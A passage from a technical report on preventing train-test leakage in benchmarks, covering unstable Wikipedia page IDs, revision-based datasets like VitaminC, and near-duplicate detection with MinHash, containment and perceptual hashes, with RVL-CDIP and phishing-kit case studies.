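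The page ID is the best single key for a wiki. According to a comment in the MediaWiki script, it survives edits and renames, but not deletion followed by re-creation. In the bug report *Change of page_id when moving makes life difficult*, swalling claimed that a page's ID changed when someone moved it to a new title. Other developers tested this and found the ID unchanged. The log of renames had recorded the ID of the redirect instead. When "Chappo" became "Chappo (album)", for example, the log recorded the ID of the new redirect at "Chappo". A benchmark maker who took page IDs from that log would have assigned the article's samples to a page with no text of its own.

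Deletion is harder to handle. If someone re-creates a deleted article, it gets a new page ID. If an administrator restores the deleted page instead, it tries to reclaim its old ID, according to ERCIM's *Help:ページID*, a copy of MediaWiki's help page on the subject. MediaWiki 1.27 and earlier versions did not do this. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Pages do not have stable identifiers* describes two further complications:

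- An administrator restores some of a page's revisions, moves that page to another title and then restores the rest. The second batch gets a new ID, although it is at the original title.
- Someone re-creates a deleted page, and an administrator then restores the old revisions. The old revisions take the new page's ID.

This happens because MediaWiki attaches live revisions to a page ID but deleted revisions to a title. Administrators can therefore use deletion and restoration to merge two pages' histories, or to move part of one history into another page. The developers declined to change this. One argued that page IDs are generally stable, and that an article's subject can always drift until part of it becomes a new page.

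These cases also cause errors in Wikimedia's own data. Wikimedia's *Analytics Datasets* include a reconstructed history of edits, renames and other events since 2001. Wikimedia Phabricator's *mediawiki_history missing page events* reports that the site's logs showed three deletions, one restoration and a move for the article "Jeff Caldwell (soccer)". The reconstructed history had only the last two events and listed the move as a creation. Developers have since closed that report as resolved. In another check, developers on Wikimedia Phabricator traced a revision with the wrong page ID to a merge of two pages.

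Most merges leave no such trace in the database, because editors paste text from one article into another. SBN Wiki's *Help:Moving a page*, a copy of MediaWiki's help text, warns that copying and pasting does not move the editing history. After such a merge, the old revisions of one article and the new revisions of the other share several paragraphs but have different page IDs. The same happens when editors turn a long section into a separate article. No identifier records this overlap, so finding it requires comparing the texts.

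For the remaining cases, the best approach is to use two keys. The person who raised the problem on Wikimedia Phabricator worked around it by storing both the page ID and the title, assuming at least one would stay the same. For a split, two samples go in the same group if they share either key, after each redirect is replaced with the page it leads to. This will sometimes join unrelated articles that had the same title at different times, but that makes a group only slightly larger, whereas a missed link can put one article in both training and test.

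Storing the revision ID with each sample is also useful because it lets a benchmark maker look up which page the revision belongs to now. Developers on Wikimedia Phabricator confirm that restored revisions keep their old IDs if the deletion happened under MediaWiki 1.5 or later, so this works for them too. The lookup fails for pages that are still deleted, and database copies made after a deletion omit those pages, as Joubert points out.

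### VitaminC: a benchmark made of edits

Some benchmarks need several revisions of the same article. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) introduces VitaminC, a benchmark that tests whether fact-checking models respond to a change in the evidence. Each example pairs a claim with a sentence from Wikipedia, and the model must decide whether the sentence supports the claim, refutes it or gives too little information.

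The collection began with the 5,000 most-viewed English Wikipedia articles of January 2020 and the articles these referred to, about 100 for each. It also included every article used in FEVER, an earlier fact-checking benchmark with claims that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia articles. It covered up to 500 of the most recent revisions of each article. All articles related to COVID-19, with 41,000 revisions, were added in May 2020. The total came to about 200 million revisions.

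Most Wikipedia edits change wording, formatting or links but not facts. Schuster and colleagues stored the versions of every modified sentence from before and after the edit, and trained a classifier to find the edits most likely to be factual. Annotators then examined 304,671 of these sentences and marked 107,056, or 35%, as factual changes.

For each factual change, annotators wrote two claims where possible. The original sentence supports the first claim and refutes the second, and the revised sentence does the reverse. One edit, for example, raised the figure for worldwide sales of Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million.

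| Claim | Original sentence (4.7 million) | Revised sentence (5.264 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota has sold fewer than 5 million | Supports | Refutes |
| Toyota has sold more than 5 million | Refutes | Supports |

Annotators avoided copying exact phrases and figures into the claims, so that a model could not find the right answer by counting shared words. The annotation produced 325,724 claim-sentence pairs.

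Real edits mostly concern figures and other facts that change often. To cover other kinds of fact, the team made another 163,180 pairs from FEVER. Annotators edited the sentence that refuted a false FEVER claim so that it supported the claim. They then wrote a new claim that the original sentence supported and the edited one refuted. They treated true claims the same way, with the labels reversed.

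Schuster and colleagues assigned VitaminC's articles to partitions at random, so all the edits to one article are in the same partition. The training set has about 371,000 pairs, the validation set 63,000 and the test set 55,000. They put articles that also appear in FEVER in the same partition as FEVER does, which is necessary because researchers train on both benchmarks together. If an article were in FEVER's training set and VitaminC's test set, a model trained on FEVER would already have learned from claims about it. The risk is greatest for the pairs made from FEVER, whose original claims might be in the FEVER training data.

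Keeping both versions of a sentence in one partition also makes a more informative score possible, because the test set then contains both versions. Schuster and colleagues counted how often a model changed its verdict when the evidence changed. A model trained only on FEVER did so in 56% of cases, and adding VitaminC examples to its training data raised this to 86%.

### Why separated revisions can also lower a score

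Leakage usually raises scores. If editing a page can flip its label, splitting its revisions between training and test data can also lower scores, because the model may learn an answer from the training revision that is wrong for the test revision.

Suppose the training set pairs the claim of more than 5 million with the original Prius sentence, labelled "refutes", and the test set pairs the same claim with the revised sentence. A model that has memorised the claim's label will answer "refutes", which is wrong for the revised sentence. It would also get the claim of fewer than 5 million wrong if that claim's pairs were split the same way.

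The effect can be large for a model that relies on memory. If an 80/20 split assigns each pair independently, a model could repeat the label a claim had in training and guess between two labels when the claim wasn't there. The claim's other pair is in training 80% of the time, and the model is then always wrong because the two pairs have opposite labels. In the other 20% of cases it is right half the time, so its accuracy is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. Under a split by article, the claim would never be in training and the model would score 50%.

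When revisions of a page are split between training and test data, the test penalises models that ignore the evidence, but it does so inconsistently. Editors may update the same sales figure many times, and a claim that sales exceed 5 million keeps the same label through most of those updates, so a model that remembers the training copy still answers correctly. The score then mixes samples on which memory helps with samples on which it hurts, in proportions that depend on how often editors changed each fact. Splitting by article, with both versions in the test set, penalises the same weakness without this problem.

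Altered copies of a claim raise the same issue, even though they have no revision history. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) changed the numbers in real-world claims, for example replacing an unemployment rate of 3.5% with "six percent". They altered claims within each existing partition, so that every altered copy stayed with its original.

Their results show that a model can easily miss a changed number even when the split is sound. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model only on unaltered claims, it accepted 96% of the true claims in the test set but rejected only 9% of the same claims after a change had made them false. It had rejected 63% before this training. Training on altered claims as well raised the rejection rate to 98%. The first model would have been even more likely to accept the altered test claims if its training data had included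 the originals, labelled as true.

### Edit datasets divided at random

Some work on edits splits revisions of the same article between training and test data. In *An Edit-centric Approach for Wikipedia Article Quality Assessment*, Marrese-Taylor, Loyola and Matsuo (2019) trained models to predict an article's quality class from its latest edit. Most of their datasets each contain the edit history of one heavily edited article, such as the English articles on Barack Obama or Pink Floyd. They took the labels from ORES, Wikimedia's automatic system for rating articles and edits. They shuffled each history and used 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

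An article's quality class describes the whole article and probably changes slowly, so consecutive edits will often have the same label. After shuffling, a typical test edit has training edits from just before and just after it. If its wording reveals roughly when it was made, the model can infer the label from the period and learn little about quality. A split by article is impossible with only one article, but training on the earlier edits and testing on the later ones would have removed the training edits made after each test edit and matched how people would use such a model.

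On the best of these histories, test accuracy was about 0.9. It was 0.40 on a separate set of 30,000 revisions of random articles, labeled for quality by people. The random split is only one possible reason for this gap, because the datasets also differ in their labels and in how common each class is. Marrese-Taylor and colleagues did find a clear case of leakage in earlier work. The code for a rival method, which read the whole article, had used the test documents in training. In their own run, that method scored 0.42 on the random articles, well below its published result.

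In *Learning To Split and Rephrase From Wikipedia Edit History*, Botha, Faruqui and colleagues (2018) built WikiSplit, a million examples for training models to simplify text, by comparing successive versions of Wikipedia pages to find places where an editor had split one sentence into two. They randomly reserved 5,000 examples each for tuning, validation and testing, and do not describe grouping examples by page.

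The overlap is probably modest here. The million examples were drawn from about 18 million documents, so most pages supplied none and many supplied just one. Nearly all the long sentences are also unique. Heavily edited pages are the most likely to have examples on both sides of the split.

Botha and colleagues also meant WikiSplit mainly as training data, and they considered an older benchmark, WebSplit, better for evaluation. Their main result, a rise in BLEU from 30.5 to 62.4, is on WebSplit. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a model's output shares with a reference text. Scores on WikiSplit itself need more caution, because even a little leakage could matter when the margin is small. A model trained on WikiSplit scored 76.0 on WikiSplit's validation examples, only 2.6 points above the 73.4 scored by repeating the input sentence.

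### Versions written from one brief

Versions of a document can come from a shared brief as well as from edits. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) is a benchmark for library cataloguing built from 62,899 documents written by language models. Each document in the newer part of the collection began as a brief that specified its subject, genre, topics, audience, style, region and length, and several models wrote from the same brief. The resulting documents are separate but share nearly every property that the benchmark tests.

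In a pilot with 600 briefs and eight models, a split that treated each text as its own document put versions of 598 briefs on both sides. When Bommarito grouped the texts by an identifier computed from the brief, no brief had versions on both sides. In this report's terms, the brief is the source document and the first split was sample-level.

The grouping covers only the 20,367 documents from August 2026. Bommarito generated the other 42,532 in late 2025, before the system stored the briefs, and those documents keep their original document-level split. The main results use both parts, so their training and test documents may share a brief. The brief can't be identified from the text alone, so the group key has to be stored when the text is written.

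In the retrieval task, the test documents serve as queries, and the system must find documents with the same label among the training and validation documents. Without a key that groups documents from the same brief, a query could have a sister document in that collection. The system could then find the sister document through shared topics and style as well as through the subject it is supposed to recognise.

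### One revision, all revisions or a division by time

The simplest remedy is to keep one revision of each page. Grusky and colleagues did this for their dataset of 1.3 million news articles with summaries, collected from the Internet Archive. When several copies had matching URLs, they kept only the earliest. They chose this rule because publishers often leave the summary unchanged when they update an article, but it also removes repeated versions. They then assigned each article to a partition using a hash of its URL.

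Keeping only one revision of each page discards most of the data and rules out any task about how pages change, such as VitaminC. The benchmark maker must also choose which revision to keep. The latest is the most likely to be in a language model's pretraining data. A random one may contain vandalism, since editors reverted 5.3% of revisions in Joubert's French data. The maker still needs a reliable identifier for each page, because a page that appears under two identifiers will keep two revisions.

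A second option is to keep all revisions of a page and put them in one group. This preserves the data but makes the groups very uneven, since a popular article may have hundreds of revisions and an obscure one only two. The extra revisions also add little to the effective sample size. If results on revisions of one page have a correlation of 0.9, 25 revisions from each of 200 pages give an effective sample size of about 221, and five from each give about 217. Capping the number of revisions per page therefore loses very little precision, and it stops a few popular articles from dominating the score.

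The third option is to divide by time, with earlier revisions in training and later ones in the test set. This puts earlier revisions of many test pages in the training data, which is acceptable only if the model will also have trained on earlier revisions of the pages it handles in use. Vandalism detectors, for example, meet this condition because they look for harmful edits to articles that mostly exist already.

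Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, trained a detector for 47 languages to predict whether editors will revert a revision. They used revisions from the first half of 2022 for training and those from the following week for testing. One part of the detector estimates from a page's title how often editors revert changes to that page. A split by article would test this part only on unfamiliar titles, although in practice many titles would have appeared in its training data. The researchers also left out edits that create new pages, so the test matches the intended use.

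The researchers did keep articles apart within the training data. In their detector, language models score the text of an edit, and a final classifier combines those scores with other information, such as the size of the edit. The researchers trained the language models on 60% of the training data and the final classifier on the other 40%, with no article in both. Otherwise, the language models would have scored edits to articles they had already trained on, and the classifier would have learned to give those scores too much weight.

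In *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2025) used a similar design for Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts. They collected two years of edits up to September 2023 and reserved the last three months for testing. Their vandalism detector had an AUC of 0.924, meaning it ranks a random harmful edit above a random good one about 92% of the time. To find 99% of the vandalism, volunteers would have to check 29% of edits, compared with 55% under the existing system.

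Tests on recent data have their own weakness because editors may not have reverted the latest harmful edits yet. The Wikidata team therefore asked an experienced editor to label 1,000 of the test revisions. The AUC was 0.932 on the 755 revisions the editor could judge with confidence, so late reverts had not distorted the result much.

These scores are weak evidence of how the detectors would perform on articles they have never seen. The overlap is less serious for vandalism detectors than for a benchmark of questions about whole articles, because a detector classifies an edit by what it changed, and that is usually new. Splitting such a benchmark by time would put almost the same text in the training and test sets.

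Dividing by both page and time tests a model on unseen pages and a later period at once. Training uses early revisions of one set of pages, and the test uses late revisions of the others. With 80% of pages and the first 80% of revisions in training, this split uses 64% of the data for training and 4% for testing, and discards 32%. An alternative that keeps all the data is to divide by time only, mark each test sample whose page also has revisions in training, and report the two groups separately. Most test samples will probably come from pages seen in training, so the score for unseen pages will have a wider margin of error.

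## Finding copies that sit under different identifiers

A benchmark maker can group samples by a reliable page ID and still put the same text in both training and test, because copies of a text usually have their own identifiers. A news agency's report appears on dozens of newspaper sites, each with its own URL. A mirror site may carry the whole Harrow Bridge article at another address. Two libraries scan the same book and catalogue it separately. A company fills in one purchase-order form a thousand times, and each filled-in form is a separate document. A document-level split assigns these copies independently, so many end up on opposite sides.

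Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *E-Waste-Bench*, audited nine public collections containing 87,830 photographs of discarded electronics. About 42% of the images were exact or altered copies of another image in the same collection. After removing exact duplicates, they found that 49% of the remaining 79,738 images had a near-duplicate (an image that differs only in small details) in another collection. Nearly all of these were in three collections that were versions or re-uploads of one another. A researcher who trained on one of the three and tested on another would have tested on the training photographs.

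Finding copies under different identifiers requires comparing the documents' contents. The methods that take the least compute find only identical texts. Methods that also find near-identical texts take more compute and need a threshold for how similar two texts must be to count as copies.

### Exact hashes after normalisation

The first step is to remove differences that don't matter. A program converts every text to lower case, reduces each run of spaces and line breaks to one space, and writes accented characters in one standard form. It should also strip the headers, footers and cookie notices that each site adds, because a banner on a mirror site can make its copy differ from the original. The program then hashes each text and sorts the documents by hash. Documents with the same hash have the same normalised text. This avoids comparing every pair of documents, so the running time grows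 roughly in proportion to the number of documents.

Normalisation determines which texts count as the same. If the program also deletes all digits, two invoices that differ only in their dates and amounts will get the same hash. That is harmless when the aim is to keep them in one partition, but deleting one of them as a duplicate would be a mistake.

The method misses a copy if even one difference in wording remains, so it finds re-uploads and exact mirrors but not shortened news stories or a second scan of a book.

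### Word shingles and Jaccard similarity

To measure partial overlap, a program breaks each text into shingles, which are all the runs of k consecutive words, where k is often five. The sentence "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1911 and replaced a ferry across the Sele" has 13 words and therefore nine five-word shingles, from "The Harrow Bridge opened in" to "a ferry across the Sele".

If A and B are the sets of shingles of two documents, their Jaccard similarity is the number of shingles they share divided by the number that occur in either:

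J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Jaccard similarity is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Suppose a sentence has nine five-word shingles, and a copy of it has 1912 in place of 1911. If the year is in five of the nine shingles, the two sentences share only 4 of 14 distinct shingles, and their similarity is 0.29. In an article of 500 words, the same change would affect five of 496 shingles, and the similarity would be 0.98. Shingles therefore work well for finding copies of whole articles but can miss copies of single questions or claims, where changing one word can greatly lower the similarity.

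Longer shingles make accidental matches rarer, but each edit then breaks more of them.

### MinHash with banding

Comparing every pair of documents soon takes too much computation. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) deduplicated 298,102 Polish documents, which form about 44 billion pairs. The usual solution is MinHash, which replaces each document's set of shingles with a short list of numbers.

A program applies one hash function to every shingle in a document and keeps only the smallest result. Two documents get the same smallest value when the shingle with the smallest hash among all their shingles occurs in both. Every shingle is equally likely to be that one, so the chance of agreement equals the Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with 64 different hash functions gives each document a signature of 64 numbers, and the share of positions where two signatures agree estimates the documents'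 similarity. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 64), or 0.05, at a true similarity of 0.8.

Banding then avoids comparing every pair of signatures. Kocur cut each signature into eight bands of eight numbers, or rows. Two documents become a candidate pair if their signatures match on all eight numbers in at least one band. A program can find these pairs by sorting the bands.

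The chance of catching a pair follows from its similarity s. The two documents agree on one number with probability s and on a whole band with probability s⁸. They fail to match on that band with probability 1 − s⁸, and on all eight bands with probability (1 − s⁸)⁸. The chance that they become a candidate pair is therefore

1 − (1 − s⁸)⁸.

At the intended threshold of s = 0.8, s⁸ is 0.168 and (1 − s⁸)⁸ is 0.230, so the method misses about 23% of pairs with exactly that similarity.

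The same 64 numbers can make 16 bands of four rows instead, and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − s⁴)¹⁶.

| Jaccard similarity | 8 bands of 8 rows | 16 bands of 4 rows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 64% |
| 0.6 | 13% | 89% |
| 0.7 | 38% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 77% | 99.98% |
| 0.9 | 99% | over 99.99% |

With shorter bands, the program misses almost no pairs with a Jaccard similarity of 0.8, but it also selects most pairs at 0.5 as candidates and has to check them. This is usually worthwhile for a test partition. Each false candidate takes only a little computing time, since the program can compute the pair's exact Jaccard similarity and discard it if it falls below the threshold, but the program never checks a pair that banding missed.

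### Containment

Jaccard similarity misses copied text when one document is much longer than the other. Suppose a test article has 200 shingles, and a report in the training partition with 2,000 shingles reprints it in full. A model trained on the report has seen every word of the article, but the two documents share only 200 of 2,000 shingles, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.1. No sensible threshold would flag the pair, and eight bands of eight rows would propose it less than once in ten million tries.

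Containment divides by the size of one document instead of the union:

C(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A|.

The containment of the article in the report is 200/200, or 1.0, but the containment of the report in the article is only 0.1. To find copies in either direction, a benchmark maker can divide the number of shared shingles by the size of the smaller set. If B is the set of all shingles in the training partition, the benchmark maker can also use containment to find a test document whose text is scattered over several training documents.

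Kocur trained language models on a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish printed between 1800 and 1918, mostly newspaper and magazine issues from the Internet Archive. MinHash with a similarity threshold of 0.8 found 411 clusters of copies, including three uploads by Google of the same scan. Keeping only the longest document in each cluster removed 418 documents, or 0.14% of the collection, which suggests that duplication was negligible.

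Kocur then held out 1% of the documents from each source, 2,944 in all, to measure how well the models predict unseen text. In the first containment test, 51 of these still had at least 90% of their five-word shingles in the training partition, and the highest share was 99.8%. Some were newspaper issues that a library had stored twice under adjacent identifiers. The Jaccard similarity between the two copies was about 0.75, just under the threshold. Others were books that two libraries had each scanned.

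Kocur returned every held-out document with a containment of 0.5 or more to the training partition, then repeated the test because the added text might overlap with the documents still held out. The highest containment was 0.998 in the first round, 0.896 in the second and 0.495 in the third, where the process stopped. In total, 180 documents, or 6% of the original held-out set, went back to the training partition, leaving 2,764 held out.

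The low cut-off of 0.5 is useful for scanned text. In passages that Kocur corrected by hand, the text-recognition software had a word error rate of 4.7%. Suppose two scans of one book each misread one word in twenty, in different places. A five-word shingle then matches only if all five words are right in both scans, which happens with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The containment of one scan in the other is 0.60, but their Jaccard similarity is 0.60 / 1.40, or 0.43. Deduplication with a threshold of 0.8 would miss this pair.

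When the training partition is very large, a low cut-off can also flag documents only because they repeat common material, such as official notices and price lists that ran in many issues. It therefore makes sense to read a sample of the flagged documents before setting the cut-off. Returning a few wrongly flagged documents to training does little harm when the held-out set is as large as Kocur's.

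### Perceptual hashes and the leakage rate

Image files need a different kind of hash, because resizing or recompressing a photograph changes almost every byte. A perceptual hash describes the picture's appearance. A typical version shrinks the image to a small grey square, measures the strength of 64 broad patterns of light and dark, and writes a 1 for each pattern above the median and a 0 for each one below. Similar images get similar codes, so the Hamming distance between their codes, which is the number of bits that differ, is small.

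Lobandi and colleagues used such hashes for their benchmark of 328,239 photographs of data-centre hardware in 24 classes, such as hard drives and power supplies. They group images as near-duplicates if each image's hash differs from that of a central image in at most six of the 64 bits. If the bits were random, that rule would produce about one accidental match in their collection of 762,129 images. Real hashes are much less varied, and an earlier version that also chained matches from image to image merged 76,558 product photographs with white backgrounds into a single group.

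They assigned whole groups to the partitions and defined a leakage rate to check the result. Let g(x) be the group of image x, T the training partition, S the test partition and G_T the set of groups that occur in training. The leakage rate is

L(T, S) = |{x ∈ S : g(x) ∈ G_T}| / |S|,

which is the share of test images with a group mate in training. It is 0.75 for a random split of their images and 0 for the grouped split by construction. The zero means only that no *detected* copy crosses the split. A pair of copies that differ in seven bits can be on opposite sides without affecting the rate.

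The formula works for any group of samples, including all the samples from one source document. A benchmark maker can use it to report leakage by document and leakage by copy in the same form, as long as they state which groups they used.

Lobandi and colleagues measured how leakage affects scores by putting the withheld near-duplicates of test images back into training, which raised the leakage rate from 0 to 0.37. The rate is lower than 0.75 probably because they had drawn at most one test image from each group, and most groups contain only one image. They scored the same classifier against two sets of test labels, one from human annotators and one from the AI model that had also labelled the training images.

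Accuracy rose by 3.0 points on the model-made labels but by less than 0.1 points on the human labels, from 64.3%. Even on the 3,588 test images with a copy in the training set, the gain on human labels was within the margin of error. A classifier that memorises a copy learns the label the AI model gave it, which is often wrong. Repeating a wrong label counts as correct only when the test labels contain the same mistake.

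This result is weak evidence that copies are harmless in other benchmarks. In most of them, the same annotators or archive supplied both the training and test labels, so a memorised label usually matches the test label, even when it is wrong. The 3.0 points are probably a better guide for those benchmarks. The leakage experiment was also a single training run, and macro-F1, which weights all classes equally, did rise by 1.3 points on human labels.

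Grouping near-duplicates does not replace grouping by source document. A product page may show the same part in several photographs, taken from different angles, whose hashes differ. When Lobandi and colleagues removed training images that came from the same web page as a test image, accuracy fell by 0.7 points. A single run cannot establish a drop that small, and the smaller training set may account for some of it. A benchmark maker who knows each image's source page should also put all images from that page in the same split.

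### Rescans and forms in RVL-CDIP

Perceptual hashes are a poor choice for finding copies among scanned documents. RVL-CDIP, the standard benchmark for sorting scanned pages by type, has 400,000 page images in 16 categories, such as letter, invoice and résumé. The pages come from documents that American tobacco companies released through litigation. Archivists appear to have scanned many documents more than once, and the companies filled in the same forms repeatedly. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, explain that scanner noise and slight distortion can give two scans of one page quite different perceptual hashes. The hashes can also miss two filled-in copies of the same form, because the filled-in text affects the hash.

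Three audits have looked for copies in this benchmark by other means. Larson, Lim and Leach (2023), in *On Evaluation of Document Classification with RVL-CDIP*, used CLIP, a model that turns an image into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. Similar images get similar embeddings, and the cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures their similarity. Larson and colleagues paired each test page with the most similar training page of the same category, and the median similarity of these pairs was 0.958. They examined 1,086 pairs by eye. Of those above the median, 64.1% were either the same document or two documents on one template. Half of all test pages are above the median, so they estimated that at least 0.5 × 0.641, or 32%, have a copy or a document on the same template in the training set.

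The second audit, Larson, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Revising RVL-CDIP*, put the figure at about 35%. Larson and Leach reached 35.2% a few months later, with a method that has two stages:

1. CLIP proposes the ten most similar training pages for each test page, from any category.
2. Two programs check each proposed pair. One matches small visual features, such as corners and line ends, between the two images. The other compares the recognised text by finding long runs of characters that both pages contain. A pair counts as a copy if at least 100 features match and the text similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least 0.2.

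They chose these thresholds by judging 1,472 pairs by hand, 403 of which were real copies. The method found 82.9% of those copies and accepted no false ones, so 35.2% is a lower bound.

The rate varies enormously by category.

| Category | Test pages with a counterpart in training |
|---|---|
| Specification | 82.2% |
| Invoice | 68.8% |
| Questionnaire | 61.6% |
| Résumé | 57.6% |
| Letter | 11.9% |
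| Email | 7.0% |
| Handwritten | 4.0% |
| File folder | 2.0% |

Standard forms and data sheets have the most copies, and pages with a layout of their own have the fewest.

The second stage is essential because CLIP rates all printed emails as similar. In the 2023 audit, emails had the highest average similarity to their nearest training page of any category, at 0.976, and specifications were close behind at 0.972. But only 7% of emails have a real counterpart, compared with 82% of specifications. A single cut-off on CLIP's similarity score would therefore have flagged thousands of unrelated emails.

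Whether two filled-in copies of the same form should count as duplicates depends on the task. They should here, because the benchmark asks for the type of a page, and the printed form determines the type. If a benchmark asked for the amount written on the form, the shared layout would help a model find the right box but would not reveal the answer.

### What removing the copies did to scores

Larson and Leach rescored 25 models on the 25,923 test pages without a detected counterpart. They had also corrected the benchmark's labels, about 10.5% of which were wrong, and retrained 13 of the models on the corrected labels. The table shows percent accuracy for some of the models. The support vector machine (SVM) is a simple classifier based on word frequencies. The last two models were never trained on RVL-CDIP, so copies in its training partition could not have helped them.

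| Model | Original labels, all pages | Original labels, no copies | Corrected labels, all pages | Corrected labels, no copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3 | 94.8 | 93.0 | 97.5 | 96.6 |
| BERT | 92.3 | 89.4 | 95.7 | 93.8 |
| AlexNet | 89.3 | 85.8 | 92.8 | 90.4 |
| SVM on word frequencies | 88.9 | 84.7 | 93.4 | 90.3 |
| SigLIP, not trained on the benchmark | 56.2 | 57.6 | 61.3 | 64.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, not trained on the benchmark | 67.6 | 65.3 | 72.8 | 71.6 |

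Under the original labels, every model that had trained on the benchmark scored between 1.8 and 4.2 points lower on pages without copies than on the full test set. These drops understate the difference between pages with and without copies, because the full test set contains both. LayoutLMv3 scored 94.8% overall and 93.0% on pages without copies, so it must have been right on about 98% of the pages with copies. The SVM was right on about 97% of pages with copies and 85% of pages without.

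With corrected labels, the drop shrank to between 0.9 and 3.1 points. Wrong labels are more common among the pages without copies (13.1%) than among those with them (9.4%), so part of the original drop came from wrong labels rather than the absence of copies.

Some of the drop could also occur because the remaining pages are harder. Larson and Leach checked this with models that had never trained on the benchmark and conclude that the remaining pages are no harder. The scores of models that read the page image changed by between −0.1 and +1.4 points under the original labels, and Jev, which read the recognised text, lost about half a point. The evidence is less clear for the other models that read text, four large language models including Llama 4 Maverick. Their scores changed by between −2.6 and +0.3 points under the original labels, and by between −1.5 and +2.1 with corrected ones. The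 remaining pages may be slightly harder to classify from their text, in which case copies account for somewhat less than the full drop in the scores of BERT and the SVM.

Even the smaller estimates of the advantage from copies matter in this benchmark. The advantage ranges from 0.9 points for LayoutLMv3 to 3.1 for the SVM, while successive versions of LayoutLM, a well-known family of document models, differ by 0.2 to 0.8 points in published results.

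### Whether a new split would help

Larson and Leach found almost the same share of copies in the validation partition (35.4%) as in the test partition (35.2%). They infer that the copies are spread evenly through the corpus and say that re-partitioning it cannot remove the duplication.

If a test page has one copy under a different identifier, a random 80/20 split has an 80% chance of putting that copy in training. Drawing another random split changes which pages are exposed but not the expected number.

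Larson and Leach's claim does not hold for a split that keeps detected copies together, because a page and its copy then go to the same partition and neither exposes the other. They accept this later in the same paper, limiting the claim to random re-partitioning and advising either removing copies or assigning them to the same partition.

Removing test documents that have detected copies in training changes the mix of categories in the test set. It leaves only 440 of the 2,472 specifications but takes out just 50 of the 2,527 file folder pages. A grouped split could keep the categories balanced, although templates with many filled-in forms would make some groups large, and turning pairs of copies into groups needs some care. A new split would require retraining every model, whereas Larson and Leach could score published models directly on the reduced test set.

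Neither removing nor grouping pages deals with copies that the search missed. If each page had at most one copy and the search found 82.9% of copies, about 42% of test pages would have a counterpart. About 7% of the original test pages would then still have one after the detected copies were removed or grouped.

### Pages built from an unknown kit

Benchmark makers sometimes know that many documents share an origin but not which ones. For example, phishing websites imitate a bank or a shop to steal passwords, and criminals often build them from kits of ready-made web pages. Two sites from one kit can have different addresses but imitate the same login page and share most of their code. Grouping by kit would be the natural choice, but nobody records which kit produced a page.

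In *PhreshPhish*, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) used a dataset of about 617,000 pages, 250,000 of them phishing pages. They split the data by time, with the latest 30% for testing, then compared each test page with the training pages and dropped it if it was too similar to any of them.

Their measure of similarity uses TF-IDF, which gives a term in a page a high weight if it is frequent in that page and rare in others. The cosine distance between two lists of weights is 0 if they have the same proportions and 1 if the pages share no terms. Because the distance depends only on proportions, it tolerates reordering of a page's elements better than shingles do. To avoid comparing every pair, Dalton and colleagues used locality-sensitive hashing, a family of methods that includes MinHash banding. Similar items are likely to get the same code, so the program only compares pages whose codes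 match.

The paper's pseudocode does not match this description. Read literally, it adds training pages to the test set when they are far enough from a test page. Anyone who reuses the method should keep a test page only if its distance from every candidate training page is at least the threshold.

Criminals reuse kits, so a deployed detector will meet many new pages from kits it has already trained on. Dropping test pages in this way removes exactly those pages, so the score mostly describes performance on unfamiliar designs. It is probably lower than the detection rate users would see, but it is better evidence of whether a model can recognise a new kit. Reporting the score with and without these pages would give both figures.

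When they made their final benchmarks, Dalton and colleagues also removed test pages that resembled each other. This keeps one widely used kit from dominating the score, but it doesn't affect leakage.

### Copies that these methods miss

All the text methods above rely on shared wording, so they fail when a copy says the same thing in different words or letters.

Editions that use a different spelling are the mildest case. Kocur's corpus combines scans in their original spelling with literary texts whose publisher had modernised the spelling. For example, "commission" is *komisya* in many older editions and *komisja* in modern Polish. If the spelling of one word in ten differs, a five-word shingle stays the same with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and the Jaccard similarity of the two editions is 0.42. If one word in five differs, the similarity falls to 0.20 and the containment to 0.33, below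 Kocur's cut-off of 0.5. Scanning errors lower both figures further.

Kocur accepts that such leakage may remain. It is probably small in this corpus, since only 20 of the 2,764 held-out documents come from the modernised source, and newspaper issues, which make up most of the rest, rarely appear in a second edition. The risk would be greater in a corpus of novels or religious texts. A benchmark maker can reduce the leakage by converting a temporary copy of every text to modern spelling and comparing the copies, leaving the published texts unchanged.

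Translations share almost no shingles with the original apart from names and numbers. If a benchmark includes articles in several languages, questions about the German article on the Harrow Bridge may be in the training set while questions about the English one are in the test set. Embeddings from a multilingual language model can help find pairs of texts with similar meaning, much as CLIP helps find similar pages. These pairs need a second check, because two articles about different bridges can be as close in meaning as two versions of one article.

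Paraphrases are the hardest copies to find, because no clear line separates a rewritten article from an independent one on the same subject. A newspaper that rewrites an agency's report may keep the facts and the order of the paragraphs without repeating any five words in a row. Lowering the similarity threshold on embeddings enough to catch such pairs will also group independent reports of the same event. Searches for rewritten test items in a language model's pretraining data have the same weakness.

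When the benchmark maker generates the different versions, as Chakravorty and Bommarito did, a stored record of each text's origin makes the search unnecessary.

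## Assigning the groups to training and test

A benchmark maker who knows which documents are revisions of one page, which share a brief and which are copies has, in effect, a list of links. A link is a pair of documents that must go to the same partition. Four steps turn the list into a split:

1. Put all the links in one list, whatever the reason for each.
2. Join linked documents into groups.
3. Assign each whole group to training, validation or test.
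4. Cut the documents into samples, and give each sample the partition of its document.

### From links to connected components

If document A must stay with B, and B with C, then A must stay with C, even if no link joins A and C directly. All the documents linked in this way, directly or through others, form a connected component, and the split must put the whole component in either training or test.

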